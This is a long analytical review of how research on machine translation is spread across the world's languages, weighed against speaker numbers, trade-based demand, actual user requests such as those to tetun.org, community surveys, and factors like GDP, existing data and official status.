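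Counts of papers show a similar pattern. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* found 100 papers in the ACL Anthology that mentioned Sinhala, 94 that mentioned Hausa and 35 that mentioned Sindhi. Searching Google Scholar for each name together with "natural language processing" gave 1,130, 779 and 653 results, though many are false matches, so the true totals are lower. The three languages rank in the same order in both sources, but Sinhala has almost three times as many results as Sindhi in the ACL Anthology and less than twice as many in Google Scholar.

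Counts also depend on which part of a paper researchers search. Massoud and Ahmadi found that only 28% of the Anthology's 80,314 papers name any language in the title or abstract. A count like Belay and colleagues' will therefore miss papers that test a system on many languages without listing them there, while a full-text search also picks up passing mentions.

A language can rank very differently in different branches of research. In *Large Multimodal Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Lupaşcu, Rogoz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 117 studies of models that combine text with images, sound or video. They excluded English, Mandarin and other well-resourced languages, and found 31 studies for Hindi, 21 for Bengali and 19 for Malayalam. The corresponding figures in the translation table were 4, 2 and 0. Researchers therefore don't ignore Bengali altogether, even though it is nearly absent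 from the translation contests.

Lupaşcu and colleagues also describe the link between a language's number of speakers and its number of studies as weak. They point out that Swahili has fewer studies than Malayalam despite having about 200 million speakers. But that number is uncertain, as Belay and colleagues give 150 million and Tan and Duan give 87 million. Using the lowest estimate would raise Swahili's rate in the African table from 0.93 papers per million speakers to 1.6, about the same as Zulu's.

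### How strong the link with speakers is

| Source | What it measures | Languages compared | Correlation with speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blasi and colleagues | Translation studies | 30 | 0.25 |
| Belay and colleagues | Papers on African languages | 17 | 0.43 |
| Occhini and colleagues | Models on Hugging Face | 1,732 | 0.55 |

The first two correlations use ranks and the last uses logarithms, so small differences between them mean little. All three are positive, and the one for Hugging Face, which covers by far the most languages, is too strong to be chance. On its own, the translation table's 0.25 could have meant no link, but the other two correlations make a real but weak link much more likely. Even the strongest leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained.

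## Which language pairs need translation, judged by population and by trade?

A count of studies per million speakers treats the need for translation as proportional to the number of speakers. Blasi and colleagues use a more flexible measure. They define a language's demand, meaning its share of the world's need for translation, as

d_l = n_l^τ / Σ n^τ

where n_l is the number of speakers of language l and the sum runs over all languages. The exponent τ (tau) lies between 0 and 1. At τ = 1, a language's share of demand is its share of speakers, so every speaker counts equally. At τ = 0, n^τ is 1 for every language, so every language counts equally, whether it has a billion speakers or fifty.

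In a world with only three languages, the shares would be:

| Speakers | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 99.0% | 90.1% | 33.3% |
| 1 million | 1.0% | 9.0% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 33.3% |

The middle column uses the square roots of the three numbers, which are 10,000, 1,000 and 100. These add up to 11,100, so the largest language's share is 10,000 / 11,100, or 90.1%. Under this weighting, each speaker of the smallest language counts 100 times as much as a speaker of the largest. Choosing τ is a moral decision, so data can't show whether this weighting is right.

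German gets far more research than Bengali, but no value of τ from 0 to 1 gives it more demand. On the speaker numbers that Blasi and colleagues use, demand for Bengali is 7.7 times that for German at τ = 1, where demand is proportional to the number of speakers, 2.8 times at τ = 0.5, and the same at τ = 0, where all languages count equally. Counting 80 million German speakers instead of 30.4 million lowers the ratio at τ = 1 to 2.9.

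### From languages to pairs

The number of Bengali speakers doesn't show whether they need translation from English, Hindi or Arabic. Multiplying two languages' speaker counts measures the need for translation between them only if people deal with speakers of other languages at random. By that measure, Nepali speakers would need translation from Mandarin three times as much as from Hindi, because Mandarin has three times as many speakers, even though India borders Nepal on three sides.

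Blasi and colleagues suggest using trade to fill this gap. They set the demand for translation from language s into language t equal to the share of imports that t's speakers buy from speakers of s:

demand(s → t) = imports of t's speakers from s's speakers / all imports of t's speakers

For each t, these shares add up to 1. Blasi and colleagues don't explain why translation should go from the exporter's language into the importer's, but imported goods often come with labels, manuals and contracts that the buyer has to read.

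Measured by trade, demand for translation into Azerbaijani, for example, depends on where Azerbaijan buys its imports. In 2017, it bought 16.8% from Russia, 14.7% from Turkey, 11.2% from China, 8.5% from the United States, and 5.5% each from Ukraine and Germany. The other 38% came from smaller suppliers. Demand is therefore 0.168 from Russian, 0.147 from Turkish and 0.112 from Chinese. Countries that share a language, such as Germany and Austria, have their trade combined, so demand from English is 0.085 plus the shares of other English-speaking countries.

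Exports can be used in the same way, with the share of s's exports that goes to speakers of t. The two versions give these rankings:

| Rank | By imports | By exports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Russian to Belarusian | Belarusian to Russian |
| 2 | Russian to Kazakh | Mongolian to Mandarin |
| 3 | Russian to Armenian | Albanian to Italian |
| 4 | Russian to Mongolian | Armenian to Russian |
| 5 | Russian to Mandarin | Tagalog to Japanese |
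| 6 | Spanish to Somali | Nepali to Hindi |
| 7 | Hindi to Nepali | Azerbaijani to Italian |
| 8 | Italian to Albanian | Serbian to Bosnian |
| 9 | Lithuanian to Latvian | Latvian to Lithuanian |
| 10 | Russian to Azerbaijani | Malay to Japanese |
| 11 | Mandarin to Burmese | Lithuanian to Russian |
| 12 | Russian to Finnish | Burmese to Mandarin |
| 13 | Russian to Ukrainian | Estonian to Finnish |
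| 14 | Mandarin to Thai | Bosnian to Croatian |
| 15 | Japanese to Tagalog | Georgian to Russian |

Russian is the source or target in 12 of the 30 entries, and English in none. Blasi and colleagues say that researchers rarely if ever study several of these pairs, including Belarusian–Russian, Mongolian–Mandarin, Albanian–Italian and Russian–Armenian. By contrast, WMT (2024) provided data for 11 language pairs in its general translation contest, and nine of them included English. The other two, Czech–Ukrainian and Japanese–Chinese, are not in the trade rankings.

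Trade also creates a need for translation to and from English. The United States buys about four-fifths of Mexico's exports, and Mexico exports more than any other Spanish-speaking country, so Spanish to English ought to be in the export column. Blasi and colleagues analyse translation involving English separately, so they probably left it out of these rankings, though they don't say so. The rankings can still show which pairs without English have close trading ties, and most of those pairs get very little research.

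### How far to trust the rankings

The countries at the top are mostly small because the rankings use shares of trade, not amounts. Suppose one country imports $6 billion of goods, 50% of it from a neighbour, and another imports $600 billion, 10% of it from a single partner. The first pair of countries ranks far higher, though the second has twenty times as much trade. Blasi and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking ignores population.

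In effect, the import ranking uses τ = 0, since each target language has a total demand of 1 however many people speak it. The two measures can be combined by multiplying them:

demand(s → t) = d_t × (share of t's imports that comes from speakers of s)

With τ = 1, this changes the order a great deal. Blasi and colleagues' table lists 19.5 million speakers of Azerbaijani and 232.8 million of Bengali, so translation into Bengali from any language whose speakers supply more than 1.4% of Bengali speakers' imports would rank above translation from Russian into Azerbaijani. With τ = 0.5, the threshold would be 4.9%. Such a ranking would include many more of the large Asian languages.

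Using the value of trade directly would also favour large economies, but it would count dollars instead of people, so communities that buy and sell little would almost disappear from the figures. Using shares of trade avoids this for a poor country as a whole, but not for the people within it who trade little. A herder who buys nothing from abroad does not affect the figures, even if the nearest doctor speaks another language.

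Some entries look like errors, such as Spanish to Somali, which is sixth by imports, four places above Russian to Azerbaijani. If the ranking used the same kind of figures as the Azerbaijani example, Spanish-speaking countries would have to supply more than 16.8% of Somalia's imports. But Spain exported $16.7 million of goods to Somalia in 2023, according to the trade-data site OEC. Mauritius Trade's *Trade Profile* puts Somalia's total imports of goods at $5.76 billion in 2022, so Spain's share was about 0.3%. Even the whole European Union accounted for only 3% of Somalia's trade in 2025, according to GSP Hub, a website about EU trade preferences.

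Poor data may explain the entry. Somalia doesn't belong to the World Trade Organization, and the WTO's *Somalia* page has no import figures. OEC reconstructs the country's trade from its partners' reports. The files Neubig released with the study cover "all years", so an unusual figure from an old year could have got into the ranking, but that is only a guess.

Russian to Mandarin, in fifth place, is just as odd. Russia supplies a few percent of China's imports, far less than 16.8%. China does supply a large part of Russia's, so the entry may be reversed. The ranking can help identify pairs worth looking into, but its exact positions mean little because two of the top six entries are doubtful.

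Trade can also change much faster than the need for translation. Ukraine banned imports from Russia in 2022, which would cut demand for translation from Russian into Ukrainian to almost nothing if demand were measured by trade, but Ukrainians still had Russian documents to read.

### Countries and languages

Trade statistics describe countries, and most countries have many languages. *The Domestic and International Common Language (DICL) Database* (Gurevich, Herman and colleagues, 2024) uses Ethnologue's data on 6,674 languages to measure how far the people of 242 countries and territories share languages. The average country has 47 languages and the median country 17. Cameroon has nearly 170 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo more than 200. No trade statistics show which of those languages importers speak or their customers read.

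Blasi and colleagues note that their method is straightforward only when a language belongs clearly to one country. It can go wrong even for a language that seems to, such as Belarusian. Many people in Belarus mainly speak Russian, but the method credits their purchases to Belarusian.

Ranking language pairs by international trade leaves out trade within a country. A Tamil speaker in Chennai who buys from a Marathi speaker in Mumbai may need translation as much as any importer. Gurevich and colleagues report that an earlier study using their data found more domestic trade in countries where more people share a native language, so language differences probably matter for this trade too. India alone has several languages with tens of millions of speakers each, and this method misses the demand for translation between them.

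### Traders who already share a language

Heavy trade creates less need for translation when the traders already share a language. Gurevich and colleagues count 264 million users of Russian, 58% of them native speakers. The other 110 million or so learned it later, and many of them live in the former Soviet republics that fill the import column. English has 1,122 million users, about two-thirds of whom learned it later. A Japanese buyer and a Filipino seller will probably write to each other in English.

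This makes the pairs with Russian weaker candidates than their positions suggest, though some need remains. An Armenian importer may read Russian well, while a teenager who buys the imported medicine can't read the leaflet. Serbian to Bosnian and Bosnian to Croatian are weaker candidates still, because speakers of all three languages generally understand each other.

It would be better to count trade only where people don't share a language. Gurevich and colleagues' database could help with this. For native languages, they calculate

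CNL(i, j) = Σ l_ki × l_kj

where l_ki is the share of country i's people who speak language k natively, l_kj is the same for country j, and the sum runs over all languages. The result is the chance that a randomly chosen person from each country will have the same native language. If 60% of one country and 50% of another speak Russian natively, and they have no other native language in common, the chance is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. A second index adds languages that people learned later, which is closer to what matters for trade, but it has no values for 46 countries, including Somalia, Vietnam, and Bosnia and Herzegovina.

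They also score related languages by how much of their family tree they share. If two languages separate after seven branchings, and lie ten and eleven steps from their common ancestor, their proximity is 7 / 10.5, or about 0.67. The score gives a rough idea of which neighbours might understand each other, though it measures ancestry, not comprehension.

Burmese–Mandarin does better on these tests than most pairs. It appears in both columns, so the trade is important to Myanmar in both directions. In Gurevich and colleagues' data, Myanmar is also among the five countries that share the fewest spoken languages, on average, with the rest of the world, so its traders are less likely to have another language they could use instead. Burmese has about 31 million speakers, so the pair would still rank fairly high if population were taken into account. Albanian–Italian and Nepali–Hindi are also in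 both columns, but many Albanians know some Italian, and many Nepalis understand Hindi.

### Trade as a result of communication

A deeper problem with judging need by trade is that people trade more when they can understand each other. Egger and Lassmann (2012), in *The language effect in international trade*, combined 701 estimates from 81 articles and found that a common language raises trade between two countries by 44% on average. If two pairs of countries differ only in whether they share a language, a trade-based measure would therefore show higher demand for translation in the pair that does, even though that pair needs it less.

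The 44% may be too low. *Native language, spoken language, translation and trade* (Melitz and Toubal, 2014) covers 195 countries and accounts for native languages, languages learned later, official languages and how closely related the languages are. Together these had at least twice the effect on trade of the usual yes-or-no measure of a common language. *Language and foreign trade* (Melitz, 2008) found that direct communication explains trade much better than communication through translation, though translation makes its own contribution.

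Studies that compare countries can't easily isolate the effect of language on trade, because countries with a common language often also share a border, a colonial past or a religion. Gurevich and colleagues still found a link between language and trade after allowing for all of these, but they describe it as a correlation, not proof that language is the cause.

### The eBay experiment

In 2014 eBay replaced Bing Translator with its own system for shoppers in Spanish-speaking Latin America. The new system translated a buyer's Spanish search into English, found matching American listings, and showed their titles in Spanish. Nothing else about buying or selling changed, so economists could isolate the effect of translation.

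Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, compared American exports on eBay to these countries with exports to countries that didn't get the new system, before and after the change. They estimated

log(exports) = β × (new system × after) + country effect + month effect + exchange-rate effect + error

The country effects account for lasting differences, such as Canada always buying more than Peru, and the month effects account for anything that affects every country at once, such as Christmas. β is the extra growth in the countries with the new system. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. They had followed similar trends in the year before the change.

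In the 2018 working paper, the number of items exported rose by 17.5% when the comparison covered six months on either side of the change. The value of exports rose less, by 13.1%, partly because average prices fell slightly. American sellers might have diverted goods from other countries to Latin America, which would exaggerate the effect, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared eBay's exports with total American exports to the same Latin American countries. In that comparison, the value rose by 11.8%. They found no unusual rise in new buyers, so heavier advertising is an unlikely explanation. The final version of *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019) lowered the main estimate to 10.9%, which is the figure to use.

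A modest improvement in translation had a large effect on trade. Three language experts accepted 90% of the translated item titles, up from 82%, according to the MIT News article *When machine learning packs an economic punch*. Brynjolfsson told MIT News that the extra trade was equivalent to making the world 26% smaller.

The gains also varied as one would expect if better translation caused them. In the working paper, exports of varied goods such as clothing and antiques rose by 18.7%, compared with 12.5% for standardised goods such as phones and books. Exports rose more for goods with longer titles than for goods with short ones, and inexperienced buyers accounted for more of the increase than people who already spent heavily on the site.

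The trade rankings are also flawed because a dollar of crude oil counts the same as a dollar of clothing, even though the two can require very different amounts of translation. Azerbaijan sells Italy mostly oil, and Mongolia sells China mostly coal and copper. A few large contracts can cover much of this trade, and professional translators can handle those. Thousands of small sellers with their own product descriptions would need far more translation for the same amount of money.

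The eBay study covers English and Spanish, two of the languages best supplied with translation tools, and shoppers who already had a translation system. It can't show how much trade a first usable system would create between languages such as Albanian and Italian. The gain might be larger because the existing translation is worse, or smaller because fewer people in those markets sell online. Brynjolfsson warned against generalising because eBay could switch systems without changing much else, which most businesses can't do.

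Still, the study makes it hard to treat trade as an independent measure of need. In *The 2020s political economy of machine translation*, Weber (2020) expected translation to improve most between languages that already had plenty of data. If that improvement also increases trade, a ranking based on trade will show growing demand for the same pairs, and funders who follow it will fund even more work on them. Pairs whose speakers barely trade because they can't communicate will still look unimportant.

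### Migration and emergencies

Migration data could show translation needs that trade data miss, because migrants have to deal with schools, clinics and landlords in a new language. But migration data need the same correction for shared languages. Gurevich and colleagues found that migration in 2015 was higher between countries with the same or closely related native languages, even after allowing for distance, colonial ties and religion. An increase of 0.1 in their 0-to-1 index of language similarity went with about 15% more migration. A Colombian who moves to Spain adds to the migration figures but needs no translation, while a Somali speaker who moves to Finland does need it. A count of migrants has to separate these two groups before it can measure demand for translation.

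Requests for interpreters in hospitals and courts would be more direct evidence than population or trade, since each one shows that someone needed a particular language pair. There seems to be no worldwide count of these requests by language pair, and any count would miss places that offer no interpreters. Records of what people type into translation systems also leave out languages that the systems don't support.

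Emergencies are even harder to predict from past figures. Several hundred thousand Ukrainians fled to Czechia after Russia's invasion in 2022, and many of them suddenly needed to read Czech forms and talk to Czech doctors. That is probably why Czech–Ukrainian was one of the two pairs without English in the 2024 contest.

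## What do speakers use translation for, and what do they ask for?

Population and trade are only proxies for how people use translation. Martin Kay, a pioneer of computational linguistics, said in a 2005 lecture that two groups use it. One group translates to publish, as the European Parliament does when it issues a law in many languages. The other translates to understand something written in a language they can't read. Lopez and Post used this distinction in their 2013 opinion piece to point out that most parallel text serves the first group, mainly governments and international companies, so research built on it mostly serves that group too.

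Publishers and readers need different things from translation. A publisher knows the subject in advance and can pay someone to correct the output. A reader may need anything from a rental contract to a page of chemistry homework translated, usually right away, and often can't tell whether the translation is right.

### What people translate in Timor-Leste

Companies that run large translation services rarely publish what their users type, so there is little direct evidence about the second group. The best evidence comes from tetun.org, a small volunteer-run website and phone app that translates between Tetun and English, Portuguese or Indonesian. Tetun is an official language of Timor-Leste and the country's most widely spoken, with about a million native speakers. The service has over 70,000 monthly users and translates more than a million texts a month. It was the only widely available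 system for Tetun until Google Translate added the language in June 2024.

*Low-resource Machine Translation* (Merx, Correia and colleagues, 2024) analysed 100,000 requests sent to the service between March and August 2024. Most users were in Timor-Leste and on phones. The Android app alone had 71,500 monthly users, compared with 8,300 for the website on desktop computers. Requests peaked on evenings before school days, including Sundays, and fell during the school holidays. Merx and colleagues infer from this pattern that many of the users are students doing homework, though nobody asked the users who they were.

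Translation into Tetun made up 70.6% of requests: 46.7% from English, 12.4% from Portuguese and 11.4% from Indonesian. Tetun to English made up another 22.3%. Users therefore asked for translation out of English more often than into it, the reverse of the 2021 tally of research, in which most languages had more studies into English than out of it. They also asked for English to Tetun about four times as often as Indonesian to Tetun, even though Timor-Leste shares an island with Indonesia and buys much of its imports there.

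People also used the two directions for different things. Texts translated into Tetun had a median of 12 words and dealt mostly with science, health and education. Texts translated from Tetun had a median of 5 words, and everyday life accounted for 48.6% of this material. Students probably translate into Tetun to read, and people translate from it to talk or write to somebody. Kay's two groups don't really cover this second use.

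Merx and colleagues then compared the requests with the Tetun part of MADLAD-400, which was collected from the web and was the largest Tetun corpus available. A text can have several topics, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Topic | Share of text users translated | Share of the largest Tetun collection |
|---|---|---|
| Science and research | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| Healthcare and medicine | 23.9% | 11.9% |
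| Education | 22.8% | 11.3% |
| Business and work | 21.2% | 6.2% |
| Daily life | 17.2% | 8.7% |
| Government and social issues | 16.2% | 83.1% |
| Law and regulations | 8.9% | 28.2% |
| Technology | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| Religion and spirituality | 6.8% | 14.5% |

To get these figures, they first ran a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The groups were too messy to use directly, but they suggested the nine topics. The first author labelled 100 requests by hand, and the team tested four automatic classifiers against those labels. The best was Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, which read the English, Portuguese or Indonesian side of each request because it doesn't support Tetun. It reached an F1 score of 0.76, where

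F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the topics it assigned that were correct, and R is the share of the correct topics that it found. If P and R were equal, about a quarter of the topics it assigned would be wrong, and it would miss about a quarter of the correct ones.

The classifier is too inaccurate to show whether health or education is more popular, but its errors are unlikely to explain the difference between 16% and 83% for government. Sorting by type of source gave a similar result, with news making up 61.2% of the collection and 10.2% of what users translated. However, the team did not check the classifier on the collection, which they had to machine-translate into English before classifying.

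The shares are also measured in words, not requests, so one long homework passage counts for more than many short messages. The median request had 8 words, but over 12% had 95 or more. If every request counted equally, everyday life would probably have a larger share.

The mismatch matters because a system translates best what resembles its training text. Khiu and colleagues, whom Merx and colleagues cite, found that for low-resource languages this resemblance affected quality more than the amount of training text did. To look for the effect, Merx and colleagues measured the perplexity of a Tetun language model trained almost entirely on MADLAD-400. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations at each step, so lower is better. The model's perplexity averaged 153 on a second collection of Tetun texts and 1,774 on the Tetun that users had typed.

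Some of that difference probably comes from short texts and irregular spelling. In the median user text, 71% of the words followed the official spelling, compared with 82% in MADLAD-400. But perplexity also varied by topic within the user texts, from 632 for government to 3,434 for technology, as one would expect of a model trained mostly on text about government.

The requests show only what people asked of a tool they already had. Anyone who got bad translations of legal documents may have stopped trying, and people who can't read would have had little use for the service. Tetun is unusual for a low-resource language because schools and the media use it. Merx and colleagues expect their findings to apply to similar languages, but much less to endangered or mainly spoken ones.

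### What people say they want

Interviews can reach people who have no suitable translation tool. For *Unmet Needs and Opportunities for Mobile Translation AI* (2020), Liebling, Lahav and colleagues interviewed 16 Hindi-speaking migrants in Chennai, where the main language is Tamil, and visited eight of them at home. An interviewer asked the questions aloud so that people who read poorly could take part.

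Most of the difficulties the 16 migrants described were in conversation. One woman left a repair shop with her food mixer still broken because she couldn't explain that it needed a new knob. A man at a hospital had to describe his problem through another patient. All 16 relied on bilingual people to interpret, in person or by phone. These interpreters included friends, children, strangers and, in one case, the migrant's boss. International trade figures don't capture this kind of demand, which arises within one country.

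In the team's survey of 3,105 American travellers, informal conversation also ranked highest of nine situations, both for importance (43% called it at least moderately important) and for frequency (22% encountered it at least half the time). More than 40% of responses rated medical and police emergencies as important, but fewer than 15% rated them as frequent. The team also interviewed immigrants in Seattle, who often used translation apps but found them helpful only for short exchanges. Their complaints are more than six years old, but the need to hold a conversation has probably not changed.

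Speakers of Creoles, languages that grew out of contact between several others, often under colonial rule, also put speech technology first. *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs* (Lent, Ogueji and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 37 speakers and consulted experts on the languages. Speech recognition and speech synthesis were the most popular technologies. Many speakers also wanted translation, mainly to reach information and people beyond their own community. For Louisiana Creole, which is endangered, translation appealed instead because translating English or French texts into it would give learners more to read.

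How much people wanted language tools depended largely on whether they also spoke the local prestige language. In Haiti, only a minority speaks French, and people strongly wanted tools for Haitian Creole. Nearly all speakers of Hawaiian Pidgin speak English well, and they struggled to think of a use for separate tools for Pidgin, though they did want navigation apps to understand their accents.

Lent and colleagues recruited respondents through Twitter and Reddit, in English and French, so they missed people who speak only a Creole. According to *Kreyòl-MT* (2024), a paper on translation systems for Creole languages, these people would gain most from translation, and many of them have limited literacy and might benefit more from speech translation than from text. The survey therefore probably understates demand for both translation and speech technology.

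For *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (2024), Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues asked 327 speakers of German dialects and regional languages which tools they would find useful. Most also speak Standard German.

| Tool | In favour |
|---|---|
| Voice assistant that understands the dialect | 71% |
| Transcription of spoken dialect into Standard German | 61% |
| Translation of written dialect into Standard German | 52% |
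| Voice assistant that answers in the dialect | 48% |
| Translation of written dialect into a foreign language | 25% |

The German and Austrian respondents mostly preferred tools that take dialect as input over tools that produce it, while tetun.org's users mostly asked for translations into Tetun. This is probably because a Bavarian can read a textbook in Standard German but may want to speak to a phone without switching to it, whereas a Timorese student may not understand an English textbook at all. Speakers of Low German, which differs more from Standard German and is officially recognized as a language, were keener on every kind of translation than the other respondents.

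Blaschke and colleagues found their respondents through social media, mailing lists and dialect societies, and about a third were active in preserving their dialect. Leaving out that third barely changed the order of preference. But the researchers asked whether a tool would be useful, not whether the respondent would use it, and some people may have answered on behalf of their community.

The same caution applies to *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (Mager, Mager and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 22 activists, teachers and community leaders from Indigenous peoples of the Americas, including speakers of Quechua, Maya and Zapotec languages. A strong majority thought machine translation would benefit their language, though they wanted their communities to take part in building it. Fifteen approved of translating everyday talk, and 14 approved of each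 of three other subjects: science and education, medicine and health, and culture and traditions. Users of tetun.org also translate all of these except culture and traditions.

Some respondents also named subjects they did not want machines to translate. Several mentioned religion, either to protect ceremonial secrets and sacred songs or because they distrusted Western religion. These objections are awkward for researchers because the Bible is the most widely available text in minority languages. A few worried that outsiders could follow community meetings, which their language now keeps private. Respondents were almost evenly divided on whether to publish an experimental system. Opponents feared learners would pick up its mistakes, while supporters thought users could help correct them.

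Mager and colleagues also describe a need for the kind of translation that Kay's first group does. Mexico and Bolivia recognise Indigenous languages as national languages, which they believe obliges each state to translate its laws and official documents into them. Neither state has done so, and machine translation could help human translators. Government text is therefore useful to some speakers, though it is a poor match for what most people in Timor-Leste translate.

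### Communities that already share another language

Steven Bird, a computational linguist who works with Aboriginal communities in northern Australia, doubts that most languages need machine translation. In *Must NLP be Extractive?* (2024), Bird divides the world's languages into about 500 institutional ones, which have standard spelling, literacy and formal education, and about 6,500 that people mainly speak rather than write. People who speak one of these 6,500 languages use it at home and in their community, and use a contact language, such as a regional variety of English, with outsiders. Bird argues that translation and speech recognition should focus on the contact languages, including local accents and dialects that existing tools handle badly.

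Bird (2022), in *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, gives the example of a tsunami warning. A machine might translate the warning from French into English. Local people who know both English and their own community would then explain it in Aboriginal English, and others would pass it on in the local languages. In Bird's view, the last steps depend more on people who understand the circumstances than on software. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Australian authorities told Aboriginal communities to "stand apart from each other", which was useless advice in overcrowded houses, however well it was translated. "Stay in your family groups" would have made more sense.

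Bird also quotes Kuhn, who reports from Canada that of the Indigenous communities his team had spoken with, only the Inuit showed much interest in machine translation between their ancestral language and English or French. The others were typically more interested in tools for learning and using their language. People can approve of a tool without putting it first, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the enthusiasm that Mager and colleagues found. They asked whether translation would be beneficial, while Kuhn compared it with other things a community might want.

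The argument is strongest for small communities where nearly everyone speaks the contact language well. Kunwinjku, the language Bird knows best from this work, has about 2,000 speakers, and a recent spelling standard has made some of them afraid of making mistakes when they write it. A text translator would help them little. If most of the 6,500 languages are like this, measuring demand with τ = 0, which counts every language equally, greatly overstates the need for translation, because it assigns about 93% of demand (6,500 / 7,000) to languages whose speakers may hardly want it.

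But the argument doesn't justify neglecting Bengali or Malayalam, which are institutional languages with tens or hundreds of millions of speakers, and it doesn't apply to Tetun either. Bird accepts that the communities of some less well-resourced languages, such as Irish and Zulu, want this technology, and that institutions are developing Haitian Creole as a written language.

It also depends on who speaks the contact language, and where. The migrants in Chennai speak Hindi, one of the world's largest contact languages, but it didn't help them at the repair shop or the hospital. Even in a community where most people are bilingual, some older people or young children may not be, and they have to rely on someone who is. That may work well for a tsunami warning, but less well for a medical appointment the patient would rather keep private. Bird argues from long experience in one region rather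 than from a count of how many people in each community can manage in the contact language. No such count seems to exist for most of the 6,500.

A list of the languages a system covers is therefore a poor guide to how much of the need it meets. On tetun.org, 22% of requests were for translation from Tetun into English and 47% were for English into Tetun, but a system that handled only one of these directions would still count as covering Tetun. An English-to-Tetun system would also do badly on much of the homework if it had learned mainly from government news, and people who can't read would need it to speak.

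## What does research effort follow, if not the number of speakers?

The number of speakers explains some of the difference in how much research languages receive, but even in the widest comparison it left about 70% of the variation unexplained. Wealth, existing text, government support and academic habit all seem to account for part of the rest. Their effects are hard to separate because a language with rich speakers usually also has universities, a parliament and plenty of translated documents.

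### Wealth

Blasi and colleagues tested whether the number of papers on a language depends more on how many people use it or on those people's economic output. They used their count of papers on language processing in general, not the translation tally.

Most languages have no papers at all, so the statistical model had two parts. One estimated the chance that a language is among those nobody studies, and the other estimated how many papers the remaining languages get. Each part could use GDP, the number of users or neither, which gave nine versions of the model.

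They scored each model on languages it had not been fitted to. They left out each language in turn, fitted the model to all the others, and took the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the missing language's true number of papers. The model's score is the sum of these logarithms. The table shows how far each model's score fell below the best one.

| Number of papers estimated from | Chance of no papers estimated from GDP | From number of users | From neither |
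|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0 | −20.2 | −87.9 |
| Number of users | −31.9 | −69.8 | −125.2 |
| Neither | −263.3 | −307.9 | −437.1 |

GDP was a better predictor than the number of users in both parts. The model that used only the number of users scored 69.8 below the one that used only GDP, with a standard error of 13.2, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The number of users was still a useful predictor. The model with neither predictor scored 437.1 below the best model, and using the number of users alone closed 84% of that gap.

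The result is easy to misread, because a language's GDP already includes its number of speakers. Blasi and colleagues gave each language a share of national GDP equal to its share of the population. The 1.7 million speakers of Nahuatl make up about 1.3% of Mexico's population, so Nahuatl gets 1.3% of Mexico's GDP. For a language of a single country, this means

GDP of the language = number of speakers × national GDP per head

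The GDP of a language's speakers is their number multiplied by their income per head, so it can predict research effort better than the number of speakers alone only if income per head improves the prediction. The comparison therefore doesn't show that research effort follows income instead of the number of speakers.

The method also assigns every language in a country the same income per head. It assigns Nahuatl speakers the average Mexican income, though Indigenous Mexicans are on average much poorer. Because it only captures differences between countries, it can't explain why two Indian languages of similar size get different amounts of research. Rich countries also have more universities and more digital text, and none of the nine models controlled for either. Blasi and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

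Total GDP fits the translation tally poorly. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) calculates GDP for European languages in the same way, by adding up each language's share of GDP in every country where people speak it. Here are five of those languages, with GDP per speaker calculated from the paper's figures and the number of studies from the tally.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | GDP ($ billion) | GDP per speaker ($) | Translation studies |
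|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 95.7 | 5,693 | 59,500 | 58 |
| Italian | 56.2 | 2,314 | 41,200 | 14 |
| Romanian | 17.7 | 323 | 18,200 | 24 |
| Spanish | 465 | 6,126 | 13,200 | 11 |
| Portuguese | 264 | 2,553 | 9,700 | 6 |

Spanish has the largest GDP of the five but only 11 studies, while Romanian has by far the smallest GDP but 24 studies. GDP per speaker matches the number of studies much better, with only Italian and Romanian out of order. But Spanish and Portuguese have a low GDP per speaker because most of their speakers live in Latin America, so the table would look the same if researchers favoured languages whose speakers mostly live in Europe. Five languages are too few to tell these explanations apart.

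### Existing data

Research effort may follow the amount of available data, since researchers can hardly train a translation system without text. In *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, Surangika Ranathunga and colleagues took 64 languages from a public list of datasets and counted the datasets for each, including both text in the language alone and parallel text with other languages. The correlation between these counts and the number of results in their Google Scholar searches for each language was 0.88, so the number of datasets accounts for about 77% of the variation in search results.

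The correlation between research and data is much stronger than any of the correlations with speakers, but it doesn't show that data cause research. Researchers make many of the datasets and publish a paper with each one, so research also produces data. A third factor, such as a government that pays for both, could produce the same correlation. A few languages with very large counts, such as English and German, may also account for much of the correlation.

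Better evidence comes from particular languages that gained data. Search results for Nepali and Sinhala rose steeply from 2018–19, around the time a team released FLoRes, a pair of test sets for translation between English and each of the two languages. Nepali also appeared in the 2019 WMT contest, paired with Hindi. Results for Gujarati rose from 2019, when the same contest included translation between Gujarati and English.

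Some of the rise would probably have happened anyway, because research on neural translation was growing quickly everywhere in those years. Ranathunga and colleagues didn't compare these languages with similar ones that gained no test set. For the contests, though, the organisers' decision almost certainly came before the research, because every team that enters has to write a paper. Gujarati already had roughly 50 million speakers before the organisers added it to the list in 2019.

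Contests don't fully explain which languages researchers study, because the organisers' choice of languages also has to be explained. Organisers need text for training and testing, so they are more likely to choose languages that already have some.

### Governments and missionaries

Much of the earliest widely used parallel text came from the European Parliament, which translated its debates into the official languages of the European Union. The first WMT translation contest, in 2006, used these debates to test translation between English and each of French, German and Spanish. Romania joined the EU in 2007, and WMT included Romanian in 2016. These events probably explain the 24 studies of Romanian better than the size of Romania's economy does.

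Official status also seems to matter more widely. Occhini and colleagues point out that almost all of the 116 or so languages with the most models on Hugging Face are official languages of states or international bodies, so they have schools, publishers and administrations that produce text.

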